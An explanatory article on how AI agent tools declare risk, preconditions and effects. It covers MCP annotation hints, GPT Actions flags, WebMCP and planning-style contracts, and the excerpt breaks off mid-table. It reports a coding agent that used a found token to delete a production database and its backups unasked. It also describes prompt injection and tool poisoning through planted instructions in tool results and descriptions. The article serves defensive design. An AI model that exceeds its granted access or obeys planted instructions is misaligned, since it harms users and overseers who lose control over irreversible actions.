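# How tool providers declare preconditions, side effects and risk to AI agents

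## How agents call tools, and what a provider can tell them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. The model can only produce output for other software to act on, so it works through tools, which are functions that read or change something outside it, such as a file, a calendar or a bank account. Often somebody else builds and runs these tools. Whoever does is called the provider and publishes information about each tool, and the model has little else to base its choice on. A declaration is anything in that information about how the tool behaves or when to use it, such as what must be true before a call, what the call changes, whether anyone can undo it, and how much harm it could do.

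Declarations are easiest to study in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, because many of its tool definitions are public. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, a fourfold rise that year. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant or chat program, and the server is the provider's program. The host runs a separate component, called a client, to handle traffic with each server. A server receives only what the host passes to it and cannot read the whole conversation.

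### One call from start to finish

A hypothetical travel provider offers three tools. The `search_flights` tool looks up flights for a route and date. The `hold_seat` tool reserves a seat for thirty minutes at no charge and returns a reference for the hold. The `book_flight` tool takes that reference and buys a non-refundable ticket with the card saved in the traveller's account.

A user asks a chat program for a flight to Lisbon on Friday. To find out what the travel server offers, the host sends it a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition holds a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, along with some optional fields. The input schema is a machine-readable form for the arguments: what they are, what type each has, and which ones the caller must supply.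 A terse provider might define the third tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Book the flight held under hold_id.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "hold_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["hold_id"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an interface that passes tool definitions to the model by building a special system prompt from them, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same process. The definitions therefore take up room in the model's context, and developers pay for them as input. OpenAI suggests shortening descriptions when space runs out, which gives providers a small but constant reason to leave out anything that isn't needed to make the call work.

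The model then proposes a call by producing a tool name and a set of arguments. The call has not run yet, so the host can check it, show it to the user, refuse it, or forward it to the server as a `tools/call` request. If the host forwards it, the server runs its code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The model then either answers the user or proposes another call. The Lisbon trip takes three calls: a search, a hold and a purchase.

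Forwarding is the host's last chance to stop a call. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% make a tool call wait for approval. In most of the others, the model can run any tool that the user has switched on, so whether a call runs depends on how the model interprets the tool's definition.

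### What the schema leaves out

A model can learn from the schema of `book_flight` that the tool needs one string named `hold_id`. A tool that only displayed the details of a hold would have the same schema, so the model can't tell from it whether a call will look up a record or spend four hundred euros. The schema also doesn't show that the string must come from `hold_seat`, that it expires after half an hour, or that the traveller should have seen the price first. A schema can rule out malformed calls, but it can't prevent a well-formed call at the wrong time.

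*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a split between syntax and meaning. The name and schema specify how to invoke a tool, while the description has to explain when to use it and what effects to expect. The model never sees the code. None of the five fields in OpenAI's function definition is for effects or risk; `strict` only makes the model's arguments conform to the schema. MCP has an optional field for annotations, which are machine-readable declarations, and defines four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour. If those hints can't express something, the provider can only state it in prose or leave it out.

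Providers can convey much of this in a tool's prose description. A better description of `book_flight` would include the charge, the lack of a refund, and an instruction to call the tool only after the traveller has agreed to the price. The Model Context Protocol specification gives similar advice for things that expire. For example, a server that creates shopping baskets should state when they expire in the description of the tool that creates them, so that the model has this information before creating one. The description of `hold_seat` should likewise include the thirty-minute limit.

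If the provider leaves out a condition, the model may still discover it by violating it. Servers can return errors in plain language, which the model reads before trying again. The specification's example is an error saying that a departure date must be in the future. This works well for learning that a hold has expired, but it doesn't help with a purchase the traveller didn't want, because that call succeeds without an error.

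OpenAI recommends an "intern test" for tool definitions, in which the developer considers whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. An intern could certainly make the call with the JSON above, but a careful one would ask some questions first.

| Question | `search_flights` | `hold_seat` | `book_flight` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true first? | The date is in the future | The seat is still free | The hold is live, the card works and the traveller has agreed to the price |
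| What does it change? | Nothing the traveller would notice | One seat goes off sale | The airline issues a ticket and the card is charged |
| Can anyone undo it? | There is nothing to undo | Yes, until the hold lapses by itself | No |
| What if the call runs twice? | A second list, perhaps with new prices | Possibly two seats on hold | An error or a second charge, depending on how the provider wrote the code |
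| Who else does it reach? | Airlines' fare systems | The airline | The airline and the card company |
| What could a mistake cost? | A little time | A seat blocked for half an hour | The full fare |

Computer scientists have asked these questions for decades, and designers of tool declarations borrow from at least three earlier answers. HTTP, the protocol of the web, classes some request methods as safe, meaning that the caller asks for no change, and some as idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further intended effect. Researchers in automated planning describe each action by its preconditions and effects, so that a program can chain actions towards a goal. Some programming languages have effect systems, which list in a function's type what it may do besides return a value, such as write to a file, and a compiler checks the list against the code. HTTP has no such check, so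 a careless developer can make a GET request, which is supposed to be safe, delete a record. MCP's annotations are much closer to HTTP than to effect systems in this respect.

### Tools that change things

A thin declaration can do more harm when an agent acts than when it only searches for flights, and agents increasingly use tools that act. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that perceive, tools that reason and tools that act on an external environment, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The share of usage going to tools that act rose from 27% to 65% over those sixteen months.

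"Usage" here means package downloads, not calls, and each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. Stein could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers. If each tool is counted once instead, the share that act falls to 36%, and about half only read. I would therefore not rely on the exact figure of 65%, but the direction is hard to dispute. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

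Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Declarations are less useful for these tools than for one like `book_flight`, because the provider can't know in advance whether a given click on a web page will dismiss a cookie notice or buy a ticket.

An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen when an agent doesn't know whether an action is reversible. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, and that a 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported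 that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because Railway's API had not asked for confirmation and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine and directly sent a command to delete the database, which nobody had told it to do. The token gave access to everything in the account. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the backups had only appeared to be gone.

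The agent bypassed Railway's MCP server and used the raw interface, so even perfect annotations in Railway's tool definitions would have made no difference. The case does show that the same action may be reversible through one route but not another, and that the caller may not know which applies. Railway responded by making deletions sent by programs wait 48 hours too.

### Injected instructions and questions to the user

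The bad calls described so far were the model's own mistakes, but an attacker can also cause one through prompt injection. A March post from the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that language models follow instructions in the content they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Tool results can contain planted instructions too. If one fare in the results of `search_flights` includes an instruction for assistants to hold and book it immediately, the model may treat that instruction as part of its task.

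A declaration can help the host, though it does nothing to make the model resist. If `book_flight` is declared as spending money, the host can require the traveller's approval every time, and then it matters much less whether the idea of booking came from the traveller or from the note. However, the model also reads tool descriptions, so a hostile provider can plant instructions in the declaration, which security researchers call tool poisoning.

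The provider can also put a question to the user during a call, which MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the host forwards a call to `book_flight`, the server can first return a question, such as whether to charge €412 for a non-refundable ticket. The host displays the question and names the server that sent it. The user accepts, declines or dismisses it, and the host sends the call again with the answer. For card numbers and other secrets, the server must send the user to a web page instead, so that the details never pass through the host.

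With elicitation, a provider can check a condition during the call instead of just describing it beforehand. But elicitation works only with hosts that support it, and the server has to rely on the host to report the user's answer accurately. A provider whose customers use many hosts will still need a declaration.

### Three kinds of provider

The reliability of a declaration depends on who wrote it. Some providers are honest and accurate. Others are honest but mistaken, as when the travel company cuts its holds from thirty minutes to ten and nobody updates the description. Shi and colleagues list stale documentation, vague specification and gradual changes in features among the ordinary causes of such errors. Their example is a weather tool whose description mentions only looking up the weather, but whose code also saves the city to a history, updates a profile of the user and reports the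 query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm. Other providers are malicious and might label `search_flights` as read-only while copying the traveller's details to a third party.

All three can send the host the same definition, so the host can't tell them apart by reading it. It is more useful to test whether the declaration covers every condition and effect the caller would care about, whether it is true of the code that will run, and whether anything can enforce it. An honest and careful provider can pass the first two tests alone, but the third usually requires someone or something else. The third test separates a hint, which informs a decision and may be false, from a contract, which something enforces. The travel company can sincerely declare that `book_flight` never charges more than the quoted fare, but that declaration alone is a hint. If the traveller's bank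 has set a €500 limit on the card, the bank will decline a €900 charge regardless of the description.

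## The annotation fields that exist today

The optional `annotations` in an MCP tool definition can hold a display title and up to four hints. The hints cover what the tool changes, what happens if the call runs twice, and who else it reaches. They don't cover what must be true before the call, whether anyone can undo it, or how serious a mistake could be.

### The four hints and their defaults

`readOnlyHint` is true if the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false, so a host should assume that an unlabelled tool changes something. Model Context Protocol gives an example of how a host might use each hint. For this one, the host skips the confirmation dialog.

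`destructiveHint` is true if a tool may make destructive updates, such as deleting or overwriting, and false if it only adds things. The default is true. A host can use the hint to decide when to show a warning, such as a list of the files that a `delete_file` tool is about to remove.

`idempotentHint` is true if repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment. The default is false. When a connection drops before the result arrives, the host can't determine whether the call ran. If the tool is idempotent, the host can send the call again.

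`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool can't destroy anything and repeating a call to it changes nothing. The four yes-or-no fields allow sixteen combinations, but only ten differ in meaning, two for read-only tools and eight for all others.

`openWorldHint` applies to every tool. It is true if the tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities, and false if it works in a closed domain. The schema gives web search as an example of an open tool and a memory tool as a closed one. The default is true. The other hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask the user before a call, but this one also matters afterwards, because anything that comes back from outside may contain planted instructions. Depending on where the server runs, "outside" could mean anything beyond the user's machine or anything beyond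 a company's network. The maintainers advise hosts to distrust whatever the tool treats as external.

### Annotating the travel tools

An honest travel company that follows these definitions would fill in the fields like this:

| Hint | `search_flights` | `hold_seat` | `book_flight` | Any tool with no annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | true | false | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Does not apply | false | false | true |
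| `idempotentHint` | Does not apply | false | false, unless the code rejects a used hold | false |
| `openWorldHint` | true | true | true | true |

Surprisingly, a provider following the maintainers' advice would set `destructiveHint: false` for a non-refundable purchase. They advise using false for additive operations, and buying a ticket adds a booking and a charge without deleting or overwriting anything the traveller owns. `hold_seat` and `book_flight` then have identical annotations, although a hold is free and lapses after half an hour, while a booking costs four hundred euros and can't be refunded. A host that copied the maintainers' examples would still ask for confirmation before the purchase, since only read-only tools skip the dialog, but it would show no extra warning.

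The company could leave `destructiveHint` at true for `book_flight` to get the warning. But it would be using the field to mean "this is serious", and a host could not determine from the field whether the tool deletes data or spends money.

`search_flights` qualifies as read-only, so a host may run it without asking, but its results can carry planted instructions that a host checking only `readOnlyHint` would miss. The definition of `readOnlyHint` also leaves the limits of a tool's "environment" unclear. The weather tool that Shi and colleagues describe doesn't change the weather, but it does change the records kept on the user, so its developer could in good faith label it read-only or not.

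If the company leaves out the annotations, a host should treat all three tools as possibly destructive, unsafe to repeat and in contact with the outside world. This default is far too strict for a flight search, and users who have to confirm every search may start to click through the dialogs. It also gives honest providers a reason to fill in the fields, though even the protocol's own contributors were slow to do so. The project maintains an example server, Everything, for developers to copy. olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, wrote that only one of the server's 18 tools had annotations, and added all four hints to every tool. The change was merged on 17 May 2026, nearly fourteen months after the hints became part of the specification.

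Programmers can also get the defaults wrong by accident. The Model Context Protocol's Python software kit documents a default for each hint, but a missing hint arrives as `None`, Python's marker for no value, and the host has to fill in the default itself. Because Python treats `None` as false in a yes-or-no test, a developer who tests `destructive_hint` directly will handle an unlabelled tool as if its provider had declared it non-destructive, the opposite of the documented default. The same test gives the wrong result for a missing `openWorldHint`, but works for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` because their defaults are false.

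### Why they are only hints

The specification's 26 March 2025 revision added the hints. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised an objection that contributors still argue about. According to Model Context Protocol, he thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but asked what a host could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, went further and argued that hosts should ignore all of an untrusted server's annotations, even the display title.

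The maintainers compromised by calling every field a hint, requiring hosts to treat hints as untrusted by default, and letting each host judge how far to rely on a particular server's hints. The schema includes a warning, close to Hosmer's position, that hosts should never base a decision about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. But the protocol doesn't define which servers count as trusted, so in practice the host's developers or its user must decide.

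The defaults make Spahr-Summers's problem harder. Each default is the most cautious value, so a provider can change the behaviour of a host that follows the defaults only by declaring that a tool is read-only, purely additive, safe to repeat or closed to the outside. A dishonest provider would want to make exactly these reassuring declarations. A host can accept an alarming value such as `destructiveHint: true` without trusting the provider, because a false alarm causes at worst an unnecessary dialog. But declaring such a value helps only with hosts that don't follow the defaults, since the others already assume it. The maintainers acknowledge that hosts vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

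The cautious defaults look right to me because many servers ship without any annotations, even though the useful hints are then the ones that hosts have to trust. If hosts instead assumed that a tool was harmless unless its provider said otherwise, providers would have to disclose the risks of their own tools, and every forgotten field would remove a safeguard.

The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of annotations small. They accepted `title` because a bad display name does little damage. They rejected a proposed `taskHint` annotation about how a tool handles long-running work, arguing that it didn't describe the tool's behaviour, and put that information in a separate `execution` field.

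### Proposals for more fields

Contributors have since asked for more annotations through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), design documents that the protocol's Core Maintainers accept or reject. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol counted five open proposals for annotations or related features and noted that demand was split. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies deploying MCP want many more annotations than exist now.

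The following month, some of the same people started a Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists two facilitators, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, and six participants from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. Two of the four proposals on the group's initial agenda were already in the March list.

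| Proposal | Subject | Status when the maintainers listed it |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-1984 | Governance and user experience | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-1862 | Checks before a call ("tool resolution") | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft, April 2026 |
| SEP-1561 | A field named `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal, March 2026 |
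| SEP-1560 | A field named `secretHint` | Proposal, March 2026 |
| SEP-1487 | A field named `trustedHint` | Proposal, March 2026 |

Morrow and Reichel wrote the trust and sensitivity proposal after finding gaps while running MCP in production. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811), another member of the group, submitted *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which contains code for trying out the proposal. The code lets a provider declare whether a tool handles credentials or medical, personal or financial data, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call is. The travel company could now mark `book_flight` as handling financial data and having a serious outcome. The code also includes a policy engine, which applies an organisation's rules to the declarations, and a way to keep labels attached to data as it passes between tools. Sharma's main example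 is a clinic's server with eight annotated tools.

MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) summarises a separate discussion among contributors about three simpler fields. `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that access private data, `egressHint` those that can send data out, and `reversibleHint` those whose effects can be undone. `reversibleHint` would distinguish `hold_seat` from `book_flight` with a single true-or-false value.

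The Interest Group reviews proposals and can recommend changes, but it can't make them. It is also considering whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether tool results should carry annotations too. Both ideas address a limit of the current fields, which describe a tool in general. If the travel company's `search_flights` returned fares from its own database one day and scraped them from strangers' websites the next, a label on each result could record the source, whereas the tool's single definition has to be written for the riskier source.

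### Five questions for a new field

The maintainers published five tentative questions for judging proposed annotations. `reversibleHint` is a good test case for these questions because the need for it is obvious.

One test of an annotation is what client behaviour it enables. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because it wasn't clear how a client would act differently on seeing its annotations. `reversibleHint` passes this test easily, since a host could ask for approval only before calls that aren't marked reversible.

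A host should accept `reversibleHint: true` only from a provider it trusts, because a false claim that the traveller can cancel would remove a safeguard. It can accept `reversibleHint: false` from any provider, because doing so only adds a dialog.

Tool definitions also have a `_meta` field, where providers can put information under names they choose. If the travel company also ran the chat program, it could already declare reversibility there, and the maintainers recommend testing ideas this way before writing a proposal. But other companies' chat programs would ignore a name their developers didn't know, so a declaration that works across chat programs needs a standard field.

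It doesn't help much with combinations of tools. `sensitiveHint` and `egressHint` would help more, because a host could use them to detect when a session has both access to private data and a way to send it out.

The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. Under their rule, a field that is valuable only when true is a contract, and belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Whether `reversibleHint` is a hint or a contract depends on how people use it. If a host uses it only to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, a few wrong values do limited damage. But a traveller who books three flights intending to cancel two needs an enforceable right to a refund, which no yes-or-no field in a tool definition can provide.

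This last question is the most useful of the five, but I don't think it sorts proposals as cleanly as the maintainers hope, because the answer can depend on the host. Even `readOnlyHint`, which can be a harmless hint in one host, fails the test in a host that skips the confirmation dialog because of that field alone. The user is then protected only if the hint is true, so the host is treating the field as a contract without good support for it.

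### What the July 2026 revision changed

None of the proposals made it into the revision of 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as the largest since the protocol's launch. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to tool annotations. The four hints kept their names, definitions and defaults, and the warning about untrusted servers remained.

The revision did affect how hosts receive declarations. A server's list of tools can no longer vary from one connection to another, and each list now comes with a time, in milliseconds, for which a host may keep using its copy. Reusing a copy saves traffic but can prolong a mistake. If the travel company sets the time to a day and then discovers that it has labelled `book_flight` as read-only, some hosts may keep skipping the confirmation until their copies expire, unless they have subscribed to change notices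 and act on them.

On 28 November 2026, none of the seven proposals appeared in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals. The index omits drafts and dormant proposals, so the absence of these seven shows only that the maintainers had not accepted them.

The current procedure makes acceptance harder for this particular subject. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a working group, or in exceptional cases the Core Maintainers, must sponsor a proposal before formal review. An interest group can't sponsor one, so if a subject has an interest group but no working group, the interest group normally starts a working group, which then acts as sponsor. If a proposal has no sponsor for 180 days, it becomes dormant and the maintainers close it until someone finds one. According to the roadmap, older proposals also need a sponsor before their next formal review.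 For now, a provider that wants a field for money, secrets or reversibility has to use `_meta` or put the information in the description.

### How other schemes declare risk

OpenAI used a less specific field for GPT Actions, which connect custom versions of ChatGPT to outside web services. The provider describes its service in an OpenAPI document, a standard machine-readable format for web interfaces, and can mark any operation with `x-openai-isConsequential`. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action. If the flag is true, ChatGPT must ask the user before every run and does not show an "always allow" button. If it is false, ChatGPT shows the button. If the provider leaves the flag out, ChatGPT treats it as false for GET requests and true for all others.

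The travel company can use this flag to mark `book_flight` as true and `hold_seat` as false, so that a traveller can permit all future holds but has to approve each purchase. MCP's four hints don't allow this. The flag works because it specifies what ChatGPT should do, but it doesn't state the effect that justifies that behaviour. A company therefore couldn't use it to block payments but allow emails, because both would be marked consequential. The default is also too lenient for any provider that misuses GET to change things.

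The flag may not last much longer, because OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs and move their creators to plugins, according to its *Configuring actions in GPTs*. The standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, with some extensions to February 2027. Custom actions don't transfer automatically, so their developers will have to build replacement integrations.

Developers use the function-calling formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to give tools directly to a model. All three formats are built around a name, a description and a schema for the arguments, none of which is a field for risk. This is probably because function calling began within a single application, where the developer who writes the definition often also writes the code that runs the call. That developer can add a confirmation step to the code and doesn't need to declare the risk to anyone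 else.

The omission matters when a host passes a tool from an MCP server to a model in one of these formats. OpenAI's function definition has no field matching `destructiveHint`, so the hint reaches the model only if the host adds it to the description. The host can still read the hint and act on it.

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft interface that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Its editors work at Microsoft and Google, but it is not a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, nor on the track to become one. Google's Chrome team launched an early preview on 10 February 2026, and the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group urged people to comment before growing use made the design effectively permanent.

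Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that websites use three hints. `readOnlyHint` marks tools that don't change state, much as in MCP. `untrustedContentHint` marks tools that return material from users or outside sources. It covers only what the tool returns, so it is narrower than `openWorldHint` and probably easier to act on. `consequentialHint` marks high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. The travel company could therefore declare on its website that a booking is consequential, which MCP's standard fields don't let it do.

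In WebMCP, the model itself can also use `untrustedContentHint`. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises people building agents to update the model's system instructions to recognise the hint. The same advice includes a sample instruction that classes all WebMCP output as strictly untrusted, so an agent that follows it won't assume content is safe because the hint is missing.

| Scheme | Property | If the provider leaves it out | Intended reader |
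|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | `readOnlyHint` | false | Host |
| MCP | `destructiveHint` | true | Host |
| MCP | `idempotentHint` | false | Host |
| MCP | `openWorldHint` | true | Host |
| GPT Actions | `x-openai-isConsequential` | false for GET, true for everything else | ChatGPT, as the host |
| Function calling | No risk field among the name, description and argument schema | The description may still mention risk | Model |
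| WebMCP | `readOnlyHint` | The tool is not marked read-only | Agent |
| WebMCP | `untrustedContentHint` | The output has no special warning | Agent and its model |
| WebMCP | `consequentialHint` | The tool has no special warning | Agent or browser |

Forgetting a field has different consequences in each scheme. If the travel company forgets to annotate `book_flight` in MCP, a host that follows the defaults will treat the tool as risky. In a GPT Action, ChatGPT will ask before the purchase unless the company built it as a GET request. On a website, if the company forgets `consequentialHint`, the agent lacks the one signal meant to prompt a question and has to work out from the description that the tool spends money.

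## Declaring preconditions and effects

The travel company cannot use any of MCP's four hints to state that `book_flight` needs a live hold, or that a booking uses up the hold. Researchers in automated planning have had a notation for such preconditions and effects since about 1970, and several groups applied it to agents' tools in 2026. Their experiments also provide evidence on whether a model behaves differently when it is given a declaration.

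### Actions as conditions and changes

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes. The program keeps a world model, a set of logical statements about where everything is, and searches for a sequence of actions that would make a goal true. It plans with descriptions of the robot's routines, not the routines themselves. Each description gives a routine's name, parameters, preconditions, and effects. For example, the precondition for pushing a box from one place to another is that the robot and the box are both at the first place. The effects are an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that are no longer true or may no longer be true.

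Nilsson and Fikes described each action only by what it changes, and their program assumes that everything else stays the same. An earlier system needed a separate axiom to establish that a box stayed put when the robot drove somewhere else, and proving such things at every step was slow.

This convention makes omissions more serious for a tool provider. When an MCP hint is missing, a host that follows the defaults assumes the riskier case, but a STRIPS planner assumes that any effect missing from the description doesn't happen. If a weather tool also records the user's city and its developer lists only the forecast, the description is therefore false, not just incomplete.

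Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, in *PDDL*, defined a common notation for a 1998 planning competition, so that different planners could work on the same problems. In that notation, `book_flight` might look like this:

```lisp
(:action book_flight
  :parameters (?hold ?card)
  :precondition (and (live ?hold)
                     (works ?card)
                     (price_agreed ?hold))
  :effect (and (ticket_issued ?hold)
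               (charged ?card)
               (not (live ?hold))))
```

The last line is part of the delete list. Booking requires a live hold and ends it, so a planner won't propose booking the same hold twice. The planner can also work backwards from the ticket. Booking requires a hold, which `hold_seat` creates, and `hold_seat` requires a flight from `search_flights`.

The other two preconditions are harder. No tool can make a card work, and only the card company knows whether it does. The traveller has to agree to the price, so a host shouldn't let the model mark that condition as met. The description also doesn't represent time. The hold lapses after thirty minutes even if nobody acts, but a planner that updates its world model only when an action runs will keep treating the hold as live. Later versions of PDDL can express time.

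### Hiding a tool until its preconditions hold

A host doesn't have to hand control to a planner to benefit from such descriptions. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, leave the model in charge but use contracts to choose which tools it sees at each step. They call the method Causal Minimal Tool Filtering. Their contracts are simpler than PDDL and mainly list the pieces of information that a tool requires and produces. ("Contract" is their word. Unless something enforces it, it is still only a declaration.)

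The travel company's contracts could look like this. The example adds `set_price_alert`, another of the company's tools, and `confirm_price`, a dialog that the host itself shows to the traveller.

| Tool | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| `search_flights` | `route`, `date` | `flight_id`, `price` |
| `set_price_alert` | `flight_id` | `alert_id` |
| `hold_seat` | `flight_id` | `hold_id` |
| `confirm_price` | `hold_id`, `price` | `price_agreed` |
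| `book_flight` | `hold_id`, `price_agreed` | `ticket` |

Let *s* be the set of things known so far, *g* the goal, and *R* and *E* what a tool requires and produces. The filter uses three rules:

```
The tool can run if      R ⊆ s
After the call           s becomes s ∪ E
The task is finished if  g ⊆ s
```

For the trip to Lisbon, *s* starts as `route` and `date`, and *g* is `ticket`. The filter tries every sequence of one tool, then every sequence of two, and so on until it finds one that produces a ticket. The shortest is search, hold, confirm, book. The host then shows the model only `search_flights`. After that call, the host updates *s*, runs the filter again and shows only `hold_seat`. It doesn't show `book_flight` until the traveller has agreed to a price.

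Babu and Iyer distinguish this from two weaker filters. A relevance filter would show `book_flight` from the start because its description matches the request. A filter that checks only preconditions would hide `book_flight` but show `set_price_alert` once there is a `flight_id`, although an alert doesn't lead to a ticket.

Hiding tools also gives some protection against prompt injection. If a fare in the search results contains an instruction to book immediately, the model has no `book_flight` to call at that point. The host must also reject calls to hidden tools, since a model can produce the name of a tool that isn't on its list.

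This simplification can cause errors because the second rule only ever adds to *s*. Without a delete list, `hold_id` stays in *s* after the hold has lapsed, and the filter keeps showing `book_flight`. Worse, `price_agreed` stays there too. If the traveller agrees to €412 and the model then holds a more expensive seat, a filter that tracks only whether a price has been agreed will apply the old approval to the new seat. The PDDL version avoids this by tying the agreement to a particular hold.

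The filter also needs a goal, and *GIST-CMTF* (2026) points out that even accurate contracts don't supply one. Someone who types "find me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" may want a list of flights or a ticket. If the host decides the goal is a ticket, the filter will offer the model one tool at a time, each a step closer to the purchase, and only the price dialog will be left to prevent it.

### Learning contracts from documentation and traces

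Few providers write contracts of this kind, so Babu and Iyer (2026) tried to infer them in *Contract2Tool*. They define a contract as *c* = (*R*, *E*, *ρ*, *k*), where *R* is the state a tool requires, *E* is the state it produces, *ρ* is a risk label such as low, medium or high, and *k* is an optional estimate of cost or delay.

A language model proposes a contract for a tool from the available evidence, which can include the tool's name, description, schema, documentation and execution traces. A program then translates the proposal into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" becomes `event_id`, and rejects anything malformed. An execution trace records what was known before a call, the call itself, whether it succeeded, its output, and what was known afterwards. Anything known only afterwards is an effect of the call. A failed call could point to a missing precondition, but the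 experiments relied mainly on successful calls.

Contracts based on documentation were more accurate about preconditions than effects. The researchers scored each part of a contract with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and spurious items. Averaged over several models, these contracts scored 1.00 for preconditions but only 0.77 for effects, lower than the 0.86 that models reached from the tool's name alone. For example, the documentation of a calendar search describes a list of events for a human reader, but the next tool needs an `event_id`. The models also chose the right risk label only about two-thirds of the time.

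Errors about effects matter because they can keep the filter from showing the right next tool. Babu and Iyer ran the filter at 283 decision points taken from correct solutions. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, the filter showed the right next tool 84.1% of the time, no tool 7.8% of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. When Opus also had traces, the filter showed the right tool every time.

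They then gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a library of 100 synthetic tools.

| What the model saw at each step | Success rate | Wrong tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 0.775 | 1.461 | 26,172 |
| Five tools chosen by keyword | 0.620 | 2.265 | 4,482 |
| Every tool whose preconditions held | 0.620 | 2.196 | 4,648 |
| One tool, from hand-written contracts | 0.990 | 0.010 | 2,532 |
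| One tool, from learned contracts | 0.980 | 0.020 | 2,528 |

Learned contracts did almost as well as hand-written ones. The contracts' main benefit was a higher success rate. They also reduced token use, but any method that shortens the list of tools will reduce it a lot, and choosing five tools by keyword already cuts it by 83%.

The middle row shows the results of using preconditions alone. Hiding every tool whose preconditions didn't hold prevented all premature calls, yet the models completed only 62% of the tasks. Premature calls were already rare, at about three per hundred tasks when the models could see the whole library. So in this benchmark the gains came from combining preconditions with effects and a known goal.

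The benchmark was easier than real use because its tools were mock-ups with predetermined outputs. None of them timed out, changed its behaviour or had an undocumented side effect. A model that sees only one tool can make few mistakes, so the 0.980 mostly measures whether the contracts link up. The traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks and were therefore likely to contain the links that the test required. A real provider's logs would have more gaps. For example, if no hold lapsed during the period they covered, a learner could not learn from them that holds lapse.

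The fixed vocabulary may be the largest obstacle to practical use. Tools from different providers can be chained only if they use the same word for the same thing, and nobody has set a shared vocabulary for the thousands of independent servers. Babu and Iyer acknowledge these limits and recommend that people review contracts for high-risk tools, which seems wise given how often the models mislabelled risk.

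### Effect types and footprints

Contracts can also be used to check what an agent did. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built EffectWorld, a simulated environment with 18 office tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks, and 17 tools for an online shop. Every tool declares one of four effect types. Applied to the travel company, they would work as follows:

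| Effect type | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turning "Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | `search_flights` | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | `hold_seat` | Read the state before changing it |
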